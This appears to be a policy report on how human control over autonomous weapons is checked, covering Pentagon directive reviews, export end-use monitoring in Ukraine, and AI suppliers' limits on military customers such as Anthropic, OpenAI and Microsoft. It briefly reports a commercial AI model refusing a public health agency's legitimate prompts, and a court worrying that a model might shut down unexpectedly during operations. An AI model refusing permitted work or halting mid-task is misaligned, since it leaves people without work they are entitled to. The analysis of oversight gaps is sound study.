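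| Change to the munition | New testing | New senior review |
|---|---|---|
| New recognition model | Yes, as the testing director requires | Only if the change takes the weapon outside its approval |
| Confirmation step switched off | Yes, if testers have not covered that mode | Yes, if officials have not approved an autonomous mode |
| Move from desert to town | If monitoring shows a need | If towns are outside the approved environments |
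| Eight drones per operator instead of one | Not a named trigger | Not a named trigger |
| New crew | No, but the service must certify that operators have had training | No |
| Sale to an ally | Not a named trigger | Transfers go through a separate approval process |

The most worrying gap is in monitoring how many drones each operator controls. The monitoring regime is supposed to cover changes in use, and commanders must use weapons in ways consistent with their testing and training, so going from one drone to eight might break the rules. But a unit could do that on a busy night without changing the software, and nothing in the drone would alert a tester.

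The duty on commanders is still worth having because it regulates control in use, which European grant conditions do not cover. Combatant commanders, the generals and admirals who run American operations, must make sure that nobody employs or modifies an exempt weapon outside its exemption without specific approval. A unit would break this rule if it turned off the confirmation step on a munition that had passed as semi-autonomous. But the commanders who must enforce the rule are also losing drones to jamming, which may give them a reason to relax it.

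### What the operational data would show

The testing director sets standards for collecting data after fielding, and the service that owns the weapon must monitor whether changes in the weapon's design or surroundings call for more tests. The directive doesn't specify what the data must include, so it doesn't specifically require a record of how long an operator looked at a picture, how many other prompts were waiting or how often anyone rejected a strike.

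The monitoring is meant to maintain confidence that the weapon will avoid unintended engagements and resist interference, and this purpose also limits what it can find. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or things that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. If a tired operator approves a strike on a grocer's van, that is an unintended engagement, and an investigator may trace it to the operator's workload. But there is no unintended engagement to investigate if the same operator approves 40 strikes on real army trucks without looking at any of them, so the monitoring may miss a lapse in human judgment until it causes a mistake.

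The testing office may not have the staff to look at many weapons. A June 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, covered a fast-track route for new weapons. As of February, the testing office's oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 active efforts on that route, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this oversight. Those figures don't show how many of the 110 involve autonomous weapons. The directive's testing rules also apply to weapons that aren't on the list, but for those the service will mostly be checking its own work.

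### Checks from outside the department

Congress has added reporting duties through its annual defence authorisation acts. The fiscal 2024 act requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, so they should learn of the new version even if the public does not. The fiscal 2025 act requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists a provision on autonomous weapons waivers among the notable parts of the fiscal 2026 act. The provision reportedly requires the department to tell Congress when it grants a waiver.

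These reports could show whether the reviews take place, but they go to the committees. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months in which journalists asked how the department was carrying out its new review process and officials revealed little.

The department's inspector general can audit from inside and has more legal independence than the reviewers. But the law allows the defense secretary to stop an audit that would require access to sensitive operational plans, as long as Congress gets an explanation. Records of recent drone strikes could easily fall under that rule.

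GAO published the most relevant public evidence in October 2026. It surveyed ten officials, each helping to build a different weapon or tool that uses AI for tasks such as identifying targets or processing surveillance. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI. The division that helps teach those tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February.

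Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know about monitoring. GAO also measured them against a 2021 memo, which the review's director, Alissa Czyz, distinguished from a binding instruction. The answers therefore can't establish whether any weapon skipped a review that Directive 3000.09 required, but they suggest that monitoring after deployment, which most of the directive's later safeguards depend on, is not yet routine. GAO made two recommendations, on the AI oversight office's responsibilities and on staffing. The Pentagon agreed with both but had not carried them out by 22 October, only eight days after publication.

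### Reviewers in the same chain of command

The best argument for keeping the checks inside the department is that its reviewers can examine classified source code, question the crew and compare recent strikes with the original approval. They can also refuse to let a weapon into service, which GAO and the European Commission cannot do. The US Army would need the senior officials' approval or a waiver for an update that removed the confirmation step from a munition approved only as semi-autonomous.

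In 2022, Michael Horowitz, who had co-written the 2015 primer on meaningful human control and was by then a Pentagon official, defended the original directive as a very responsible approach. Breaking Defense reported that when the department released the 2023 version, it described the directive as a set of requirements that did not prohibit any particular weapon. Outside experts told the publication that the new flowchart and working group made the process clearer without adding major limits on development.

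Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, accepted that the department was serious about having policies and processes but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The two sides partly disagree about what the directive is for. Even an approval procedure that works well will not satisfy people who think some autonomous weapons should never exist.

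A more practical objection is that the reviewers may not be independent. They and the deputy who grants waivers all serve under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who has made rapid fielding a priority. In a speech in January 2026, he argued that the risks of moving too slowly on military AI "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". In July he ordered a new portfolio manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the department's top leadership (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. A memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for its initial operating capability (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

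The new command could also weaken a useful separation of roles. Under the 2023 directive, a military service usually develops and monitors a weapon while a combatant commander uses it, so each has some chance to notice the other's failures. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities". One headquarters might then help build a drone, use it and decide whether its latest update was substantial, depending on what Congress grants or the secretary delegates. Special Operations Command already combines some of these roles.

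The reviews have some value even when the Pentagon is under pressure to field weapons quickly. It has strong reasons to catch a drone that strikes the wrong target, since the target might be American troops. It has much less reason to look for an operator who approved 40 correct strikes without checking them, because from the commander's point of view nothing went wrong. An outside reviewer would be more useful in the second case, if it could see the records.

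Congress could at least make the reviews harder to abolish. A U.S. Senate bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, would write requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons into federal law. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer of 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If such rules became law, a defense secretary could no longer drop the required reviews by reissuing the directive.

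## United States end-use monitoring: inspecting exported weapons

When the Pentagon sells a weapon to another government, the buyer owns it, but the sale agreement gives American officials the right to visit the depot and count the weapons there. They have done so for more than twenty years. Since 2022, auditors have described in detail what happened to the inspections when the weapons went to a country at war.

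### The law and the two programmes

Section 40A of the Arms Export Control Act, which Congress added in 1996, requires the president to set up a programme that monitors exported American arms. The text, reproduced in OpenJurist's *22 USC 2785*, includes the qualifier "to the extent practicable". The Pentagon's rules for carrying it out are in *End Use Monitoring*, a manual chapter from the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), which manages arms sales to other governments. Under the chapter, the programme must give reasonable assurance that buyers follow American requirements on how they use what they receive, as well as on its transfer and security.

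The United States monitors exported weapons through two programmes. DSCA runs Golden Sentry, which covers sales and gifts between governments and monitors the weapons themselves for as long as the recipient has them. The State Department runs Blue Lantern, which covers exports that companies make under a licence. Blue Lantern is more selective, because embassy staff check only licences that raise a warning sign, such as an unfamiliar buyer or an odd shipping route. They mostly try to establish whether the buyer is genuine and the goods arrived.

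A buyer under Golden Sentry must use the weapons only for their intended purpose, get written consent before passing them on, protect them about as well as the United States would, and let American officials observe and review how it uses them. A 2007 memo, DSCA's *Standard Letter of Offer and Acceptance (LOA) Note for End-Use Monitoring (EUM)*, required a monitoring clause in every letter of offer, the contract for a government sale. Sale agreements made since 29 November 1999 must also give the United States the right to verify credible reports of unauthorised use.

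These obligations last until the buyer disposes of the weapon, with no cut-off like the five-year limit on European grant audits.

### An enhanced check, step by step

Golden Sentry has two levels of monitoring. Routine monitoring applies to all the exported equipment. At least once a quarter, military staff at the American embassy record what they have seen of the buyer's equipment, often on visits made for other reasons. Enhanced monitoring applies only to a list of sensitive items, and a 2002 DSCA memo based it on "trust with verification".

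DSCA's *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (May 2026) requires officials to consider several criteria before they add a weapon to that list. These include whether the United States would lose a military advantage if the weapon's technology leaked, whether the weapon contains encryption, and whether it is portable and easy enough to hide that terrorists would want it. The criteria do not include whether the weapon can choose its own targets.

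The current list is on a restricted site. In 2023 it included the Switchblade, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024). The Switchblade is an American loitering munition whose operator watches video from the drone and can call off the attack, so it is a real counterpart to the hypothetical munition of the earlier sections. In peacetime, an enhanced check on a batch of them would go like this:

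1. Before shipment, an American military department certifies the buyer's storage site and sends the serial numbers to DSCA, which enters them in a database.
2. Within 90 days of delivery, embassy staff count the munitions by serial number. They repeat the count every year.
3. They also inspect the storage site, using a checklist for that type of weapon.
4. They enter the results in the database and give each munition a status, such as active, expended, destroyed or lost. The buyer has to tell them about missiles it fires in tests, training or combat.
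5. Every so often, a team from DSCA visits to assess both the embassy's work and the buyer's compliance. It grades them on a four-step scale from "Outstanding" to "Unsatisfactory", and the embassy then has 90 days to report how it has dealt with any problems.

The embassy tells the buyer about the DSCA team's visit once the yearly schedule is out, and 60 days before the visit DSCA confirms the list of weapons it wants to see. This notice does little harm to a count, because a unit that has sold ten Switchblades can't replace them with ten others bearing the same serial numbers. But it would ruin a check on a software setting, because a soldier can change the setting back in a minute before the team arrives.

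Staff who suspect a violation must report it to DSCA and the State Department. The DSCA director can order a special assessment of particular weapons at particular places, for instance after an intelligence report of misuse. The State Department investigates and decides what action to take, if any. By law, the president must report violations to Congress, and a substantial violation can make a country ineligible for further sales.

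This penalty falls on the government whose forces hold the weapon, unlike the recovery of a European grant. That government can order a unit to switch the confirmation step back on.

### Ukraine: inspections that couldn't reach the weapons

The United States committed more than $68.2 billion in arms and military services to Ukraine from February 2022 to June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Security Assistance to Ukraine Since 2022* (2026). Only a small part of this needed enhanced monitoring. On 2 June 2023, that part was worth $1.699 billion and consisted of Switchblades, Javelin anti-tank missiles and their launch units, Stinger anti-aircraft missiles and their gripstocks, AMRAAM air-to-air missiles, and night-vision devices. The rules required a count of every item by serial number.

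On 12 February 2022, shortly before the full-scale invasion, the State Department ordered most American staff out of the embassy in Kyiv. Six days later the US European Command suspended enhanced monitoring in Ukraine. Thousands of items then arrived with few Americans there to count them. From about May, an official made a small number of inventories in safer areas. In July the embassy's defence cooperation office moved staff to logistics hubs in Poland, where they could count weapons on their way into Ukraine. The office was badly short of staff there, with one American government employee and three local staff in March 2023.

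In October 2022 the DoD Inspector General reported that the Pentagon could not follow its own monitoring policy because it had too few people in Ukraine. Its staff could not reach the front, where weapons often arrived within days of entering the country. An official told the Inspector General that nobody had a safe way to count them there.

The Pentagon let Ukraine do its own inventories of US-supplied weapons and report the results. In September 2022, the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) trained ten Ukrainian and American staff to use handheld barcode scanners, which upload an item's type and serial number to an online repository. Both countries' staff were using them widely by November. Ukrainian forces had ten scanners, all at logistics sites away from the front. They agreed to count most items every quarter and night-vision devices twice a year, and to report any loss within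 four days. DSCA added self-reporting to its manual on 20 December 2022. The database now marks such entries "Observed by Partner Nation", so readers can at least tell who reported them.

Overdue inventories fell sharply over the next year and a half.

| Date | Share of items overdue | Value overdue |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2023 | 87% | – |
| 2 June 2023 | 60% | $1.005 billion of $1.699 billion (59%) |
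| 12 July 2023 | 56% | – |
| 31 May 2024 | 12% | $200 million of $2.61 billion (about 8%) |

An item is overdue if nobody has counted it within 90 days of its entry in the database, or within a year of the last count. An overdue item may still be in a depot, or a soldier may have fired it. The inspector general did not try to determine whether anyone had diverted weapons, so the $1 billion worth of items overdue in June 2023 is not an estimate of theft.

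Much of the improvement by May 2024 came from Ukraine's quarterly reports, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024), the source of the table's last row. When a report listed a missile as fired, destroyed or lost, American staff correctly marked it inactive, which removed it from the overdue list. The overdue rate could therefore fall without any American inspecting another weapon.

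An earlier sample of 174 items that entered the database between October 2022 and February 2023 shows more clearly who did the counting. American staff had counted 27% of them in the neighbouring country and 9% in Ukraine. Ukrainian forces had counted another 42%, and nobody had counted the remaining 22%. Inside Ukraine, American staff had counted none of the Switchblades in the sample.

### What the later audits found

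Self-reporting also produced errors. 421 items that Ukrainian forces had listed as lost, destroyed or expended later appeared in their inventory for the last quarter of 2023. Ukraine also reported some real losses very late. Of the items it reported in the first quarter of 2024 as fired, lost or destroyed, 49% were gone before November 2023, some perhaps as early as February 2022.

Weapons from third countries were the worst documented. A government that wants to give its American-made missiles to Ukraine needs the State Department's consent, but the department did not always tell the inventory staff about these transfers. In a sample of 175 such items, 52 (30%) had no inventory data. Only one of the 50 Stingers in the sample had a recorded initial count. The database also listed a batch of Stingers as Ukraine's from September 2023, although an American official in the donor country believed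 they had never left that country.

The State Department has since accepted five recommendations from GAO on tracking arms that other countries pass to Ukraine.

The US military services used different definitions of "delivered". GAO's *Ukraine* (2024) found that the Army recorded weapons as delivered when they left its depots, the Navy when they reached a port overseas, and the Marine Corps when it had confirmation that Ukrainian officials had received them. GAO picked 12 records that the Pentagon's main database showed as fully delivered but another list did not. Staff in Poland could confirm a transfer for only four, and the quantities did not match in any of those four. A condition that takes effect on delivery needs a more reliable starting date than these records provide.

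GAO also found that the Pentagon had changed its monitoring in Ukraine without assessing whether the new approach adequately protected against loss or misuse. The Pentagon rejected one of GAO's recommendations, which concerned recording alleged violations. Yet under the current manual, DSCA is supposed to keep a master repository of reported violations and give each a tracking number, which seems close to what GAO recommended.

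Golden Sentry developed in peacetime, and its staff rebuilt a working inventory during a major war, so these findings don't make the programme a failure. But counting weapons is about the easiest check an inspector can make, and getting the count mostly right still took more than two years.

### What a perfect inventory would miss

Even a perfect count would not show whether a human had approved each attack. Suppose a buyer receives 200 loitering munitions. At the annual check, inspectors find 150 in storage, and the buyer's reports account for 40 fired and 10 destroyed, so none are missing. The total would be the same if the unit had switched off the confirmation step and all 40 fired munitions had attacked without approval.

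Golden Sentry's regular checks cover possession, security and unauthorised transfer. For a fired munition, the database may hold little more than a serial number and a status. One Ukrainian report from early 2024 listed Switchblades under the heading "Loss – Expended in Combat". Self-reports must include each item's description, serial number, status and date of observation, but need not record what the munition hit, who launched it or whether anyone approved the attack.

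In the published steps, officials do not read a weapon's software version, check its settings, watch an operator confirm a target or look at targeting records. The checklists for individual weapons are not public, and one of them might include such a step. But the manual describes the checklists' purpose as verifying physical security and accountability, which gives officials no particular reason to turn the weapon on.

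Loitering munitions pose a further problem because they destroy themselves when they strike, so an inspector at a depot can examine only unused ones. To find out how a strike happened, the inspector would need records from the operator's control unit or data the munition sent back before impact.

A check on human control might have nothing to enforce, because no published American export condition appears to require a human decision before an exported drone attacks. The manual mentions a letter of intent for some drones, based on a "Principle of Use" note. In principles published in 2015, the State Department asked buyers to obey international law, to use armed drones only where they have a lawful basis for force, not to use drones unlawfully against their own population, and to train operators where appropriate. The training principle comes closest to requiring human control, but a well-trained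 operator can still launch a drone that then attacks without further human input. Individual contracts, many of which are not public, may include stricter conditions.

The general ban on unauthorised use does not require human control. The Arms Export Control Act permits sales for purposes such as legitimate self-defence and internal security, and a drone that attacks an invader's tank without human approval is still being used for self-defence. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't help either, because it does not bind foreign armies.

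DSCA restricts how buyers use certain weapons. It places extra conditions on white phosphorus munitions and on the cluster munitions that American law still allows it to transfer. Embassy staff should know how the buyer is using these munitions in operations and report any sign of a breach. A sale could carry a similar condition on human control, but breaches would be harder to notice because the damage from a drone strike doesn't show whether a person approved it, while cluster munitions leave unexploded bomblets that a villager can photograph.

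### Attempts to monitor use

In August 2023, the State Department tried to examine more directly how exported weapons are used by issuing its Civilian Harm Incident Response Guidance. Officials were to examine reports that a foreign government had harmed civilians with American weapons, consider what the incident meant for policy, and recommend a response, ranging from more training to a halt in sales. By October 2024, the department had reportedly received nearly 500 reports about Israeli operations in Gaza and had taken none of them to the final stage.

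It is unclear whether the process still operates. The Pentagon manual's current section on violations doesn't mention it. A related presidential memorandum of February 2024 required buyers to give written assurances that they would use American arms lawfully, but the Trump administration reportedly rescinded it a year later. The older legal right to verify credible reports of unauthorised use remains.

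A revived review would still test human control only indirectly. It would start from civilian deaths or injuries, and officials would have to establish which weapon had caused them before asking whether an operator had made a decision. The buyer would hold the evidence. Such a review could uncover a reckless unit but, like the Pentagon's monitoring of its own weapons, would probably miss one that had not yet harmed civilians.

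### German and Swiss inspections

Some European governments also visit recipients of exported weapons. Switzerland began these checks after Swiss hand grenades sold to the United Arab Emirates turned up in Syria in 2012. Germany made its first visit in 2017, to India. In both systems, the buyer agrees in an end-use declaration to let the exporting government check on site that the buyer still has the weapons. Inspectors compare what they find with the export records.

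These programmes are much smaller than Golden Sentry, and the German one has concentrated on small arms, which are easy to divert. They show that a medium-sized exporter can obtain inspection rights without the leverage of the world's largest arms supplier. But they were set up to detect resale, so a rifle passes inspection if it is in the right armoury. Their inspectors, like the American ones, would have no routine reason to ask how a drone selected its targets.

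### Inspection as a term of sale

A buyer has good reasons to keep foreign officials away from its targeting records. The records would show where its units operate, how quickly they react and which targets they miss. The supplier might leak them, deliberately or by accident, or use them as leverage in an unrelated dispute. Armed forces also answer to their own government, and many officers would resent having to justify each strike to a foreign embassy.

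Ukraine's experience suggests that secrecy is a practical problem even between close partners. Embassy officials said that Ukrainian forces had missed the deadlines for loss reports partly because of the intensity of the war and partly because of classification issues over items lost in combat. This happened even though Ukraine depended on the United States, which required the reports. Engagement logs would be far more sensitive than these reports, which covered little more than which items were lost and how.

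A counterargument is that buying American weapons is voluntary. Buyers already let inspectors into their depots and report the missiles they fire because they cannot get the weapons otherwise. DSCA will not normally send an item on the enhanced list to an uncertified storage site. Some sales require stricter measures, such as frequent testing, electronic monitoring or American custody, and the buyer pays for any that go beyond the usual checks. Buyers also promise to provide necessary information about how they use the weapons. The United States could argue that this promise already entitles it to ask for engagement records, though a buyer that had never expected such a request would surely object.

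The commercial argument is stronger for some buyers than for others. Ukraine had few alternatives in 2022, but a wealthy state in peacetime can consider Turkish or Chinese drones and might choose them to avoid a strict inspection clause. The United States would then lose the sale and be unable to monitor how the buyer used its drones.

Enforcement is harder than inspection. In June 2023, 60% of the monitored items in Ukraine were overdue for inventory, but the United States continued deliveries. Cutting off a country under invasion because of late inventories would have been absurd. But a buyer that disabled its human confirmation step during a war could expect similar leniency, particularly if the change helped it defend itself.

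A country that pays for weapons may not have the right to inspect them. From August 2025 to June 2026, the Pentagon received $4.8 billion from NATO allies and partners to buy or replace arms for Ukraine, according to the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2026). The monitoring rules give access to American officials, so an ally that wanted a human control condition on the drones it funded would have to negotiate both the condition and a way to check it.

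A modest version would fit into existing visits. When inspectors scan a drone's serial number, they could also read its software version and confirmation setting and compare both with what the seller approved. On a random sample of the stock, this might add a few minutes per drone, and it would reveal nothing about past strikes. It would catch a permanent software change, but not a military unit that changed the setting only for combat or an operator who approved everything. To catch those, the seller would need to ask, before the buyer signs, for a contract term requiring the buyer to keep engagement records and let someone read them.

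## AI companies and military customers: checking terms of use from outside

The United States can make a missile buyer sign an inspection clause because it is the stronger party and the buyer wants the missiles. When an AI company tried to hold the Pentagon to conditions in early 2026, the customer was the stronger party. Unlike a missile, which leaves the seller for good, an AI model can keep running on the seller's computers, where the seller may be able to monitor it and switch it off. How much a company can do this depends on where the model is installed and who may read the records.

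### Anthropic's two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for the Pentagon, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but still banned mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two bans.

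The company's chief executive gave his reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that today's best AI systems are not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no human in the loop. He did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. He called partly autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy and thought fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical. He said the department had not accepted his offer to work on the reliability of fully autonomous weapons.

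Under that definition, the hypothetical loitering munition is acceptable when its confirmation step is on and forbidden when it is off. The ban would not clearly cover an operator who confirms every prompt from eight drones without looking, because that operator is still in the loop.

The German broadcaster DW quoted the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that the military had no interest in the forbidden uses, mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that operate without human involvement. The dispute was over who sets the limits. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. No commander would want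 to make that call in the middle of a battle. The court's earlier *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* described the department's position as being that it, and not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do.

### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he threatened either to label the company a supply chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential. A little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

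The department then designated the company under two laws. Anthropic (2026) stressed the difference between them in its brief to the appeals court, and so far the outcome has depended on which law the department used.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under one law, which concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. She found that openly refusing a contract term is not sabotage, and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She also blocked Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing any business with the company. The Pentagon could still buy its AI from another company.

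The other law, a broader one from 2018, covers the security of government purchasing. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under it. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and wrecking military operations. The majority read the law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress meant the law for deceitful suppliers, not for a contractor that honestly enforces stated restrictions.

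The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing on 13 October, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

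### What Anthropic could see

In his memo of 2 March, which gave the reasons for the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic answered with evidence that it could do neither, which the government did not rebut. Once Anthropic has handed the model to the department or a contractor, it cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The Pentagon's version, Claude Gov, includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. In the order, Judge Lin described the company's restrictions as purely contractual, with no technical means of enforcement.

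This was some of Anthropic's best evidence in court, but it also meant that nobody at Anthropic would have known if the military had used Claude in a fully autonomous weapon.

The company could still ask how its model was used. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, an Anthropic executive reportedly asked a contractor about Claude's role in the operation. According to Scientific American, Anthropic has disputed that the question signalled disapproval of any particular operation, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to the use. Michael still cited the question as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would keep its software working. Other suppliers may now hesitate to ask, even when they have no other way to find out how their products are used.

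By the summer, the government had largely stopped arguing that Anthropic could switch Claude off, and argued instead that the company might tamper with the next version. Judge Lin was not persuaded, because the department and its cloud providers test each new model before they approve it, and the record contained no explanation of why those tests would miss a planted fault. The appeals court gave the worry more weight, reasoning that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version, and that the department cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber".

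The two courts disagreed about the law and the risk, but their accounts of the technology are compatible. A supplier cannot access an installed copy, though it can withhold the next version or train it differently. The customer would notice the effect over months as its old copy became outdated, but neither step would stop an imminent strike.

### Where the model runs

A model like Claude is a very large file of numbers, called weights, together with software that runs it. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a drone's picture shows a military truck, and the model runs on servers that the supplier controls. The exchange goes roughly like this:

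1. The analyst's computer sends the picture and a question to the supplier's servers, along with a digital key that identifies the account.
2. The supplier can run the request through a classifier, a smaller program that looks for forbidden uses.
3. The model writes an answer, and the supplier can check that too before releasing it.
4. The servers record the time, the account and the amount of computing. If the contract allows, they also keep the picture, the question and the answer.
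5. If the supplier objects to what it finds, it can cancel the key, and the account gets no more answers.

On a closed military network, the same exchange runs on machines the supplier cannot reach. The customer or its contractor holds the records, which may be just as detailed, and the supplier has no access key to cancel.

Checking a drone is even harder. It would normally carry a much smaller recognition model on its own processor, so it can keep working when jamming cuts the radio link. Its designers may have no reason to store every picture it classifies, and a loitering munition destroys any stored pictures when it strikes.

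| | Supplier's own servers | Closed network | On board a drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the requests and answers | The supplier, if the contract allows | The customer or its contractor | Perhaps nobody |
| Who can stop the model | The supplier or the customer | The customer | The customer, if it can still reach the drone |
| How the model changes | The supplier can change it at any time | The customer installs a new version | The customer updates each drone |

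One safeguard stays in a model's weights after delivery. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and an installed copy keeps refusing them even when no one monitors it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude was refusing some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix this.

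But a refusal only works if the model can recognise the forbidden use. If Claude is asked whether a picture shows a military truck, it cannot determine whether the answer will go into an analyst's report or straight to a munition. A customer with full access to the weights can also retrain the model to refuse less.

### OpenAI's cloud-only agreement

OpenAI agreed terms with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists a ban on directing autonomous weapons among the company's red lines and claims that its contract has more guardrails than Anthropic's did. The company runs the model in the cloud with its own safety software and doesn't supply copies to run on edge devices such as drones. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work alongside the military. OpenAI says this arrangement lets it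 "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

If OpenAI can do what it describes, it is far better placed than Anthropic was. But the published terms omit the details an inspector would want most: which records the cleared staff may read, how long the records are kept, and whom the staff could tell about a breach. OpenAI also describes these staff as "in the loop". In the debate over weapons, that phrase usually refers to a person who approves an attack, but nothing in the announcement suggests that the staff would do so.

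The contract is less strict than the red line. It allows the department to use the system for all lawful purposes, but bars the system from independently directing weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". Directive 3000.09 calls for appropriate human judgment and allows some weapons to choose targets without an operator, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that this clause rules out very little.

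OpenAI answers that the contract fixes the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a weaker directive would not loosen the limits. This could matter a great deal, since the White House has ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. But the only date in the published wording on weapons is in a sentence about testing, which refers to the directive of 25 January 2023. The clause about human control has no date, so the two sides might later disagree about whether the old policy or the new one applies.

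OpenAI's technical argument is that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which the contract does not provide. This is a good argument about the last seconds of an attack under heavy jamming, when a drone that relied on a distant server would lose contact, but it is weaker for earlier decisions. A cloud model could choose the targets by going through a morning's surveillance pictures and listing 50 trucks with their positions. Other software could then load those positions into munitions that fly to them without any help from OpenAI.

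In an internal memo obtained by the news site The Information, Amodei reportedly dismissed the safety layer as "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost a customer, so his verdict deserves somewhat less weight. But OpenAI also has an interest in its claim to independent verification, and outsiders can't test that claim because the deployment is classified.

OpenAI says it could end the contract if the department broke the terms, though it does not expect to need to. The appeals court's ruling has made threatening to do so riskier for any supplier. Judge Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a security threat. A company that keeps the ability to monitor and cut off a military customer can better enforce its conditions, but that ability also makes it look more like the kind of risk the majority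 described.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's dispute with an Israeli military unit concerned surveillance, but it shows what a supplier can detect when it stores a customer's data in its own data centres. In August 2025 The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The reporters said the system collected millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank, and some of their sources said officers had used the recordings to prepare air strikes.

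Microsoft said its terms of service prohibited storing the results of mass surveillance of civilians, and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to lead a review. On 25 September the company's president, Brad Smith, told staff what the review had found so far. The reviewers had worked from Microsoft's business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They had not opened anything the Israeli defence ministry had stored, because Microsoft promises customers privacy. The business records alone supported parts of the report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

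Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, along with the cloud storage and AI services that the unit used through them. It continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. The decision did not give Microsoft control over the recordings. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Dutch data centre within days of the first article, weeks before Microsoft acted.

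Because Microsoft controlled the servers, it could enforce its terms in a way that Anthropic could not. But it needed journalists to tell it where to look. Smith acknowledged that the reporters had sources with information that Microsoft could not get because of its privacy commitments. An earlier review, which Microsoft described in May 2025, had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. The company cautioned at the time that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

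Mass surveillance is also about the easiest misuse to spot in business records, because it takes so much storage. The Guardian put the collection of calls at up to 8,000 terabytes, which somebody has to pay to store every month. Choosing targets can take far less data. A picture of a single truck might take up five megabytes, so a thousand of them would come to five gigabytes, less than a millionth of the phone archive. A customer could therefore use a hosted model to choose every target in a small war without anything unusual appearing on its bill.

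The privacy promise is reasonable, because hospitals, banks and governments would not use a cloud service whose staff could read their files whenever they became suspicious. Any right to inspect stored content would therefore have to be narrow, and the customer would have to accept it before sending any data.

### What a complete log would leave out

Suppose a supplier has solved all these problems. It keeps every request and answer, and an investigator with the right clearance may read them. The log shows that at 14:02:10 a military account sent a picture and asked what it contained. Two seconds later the model replied that it probably contained a military truck and gave the truck's position. The investigator knows from a news report that a munition hit a truck there a minute later.

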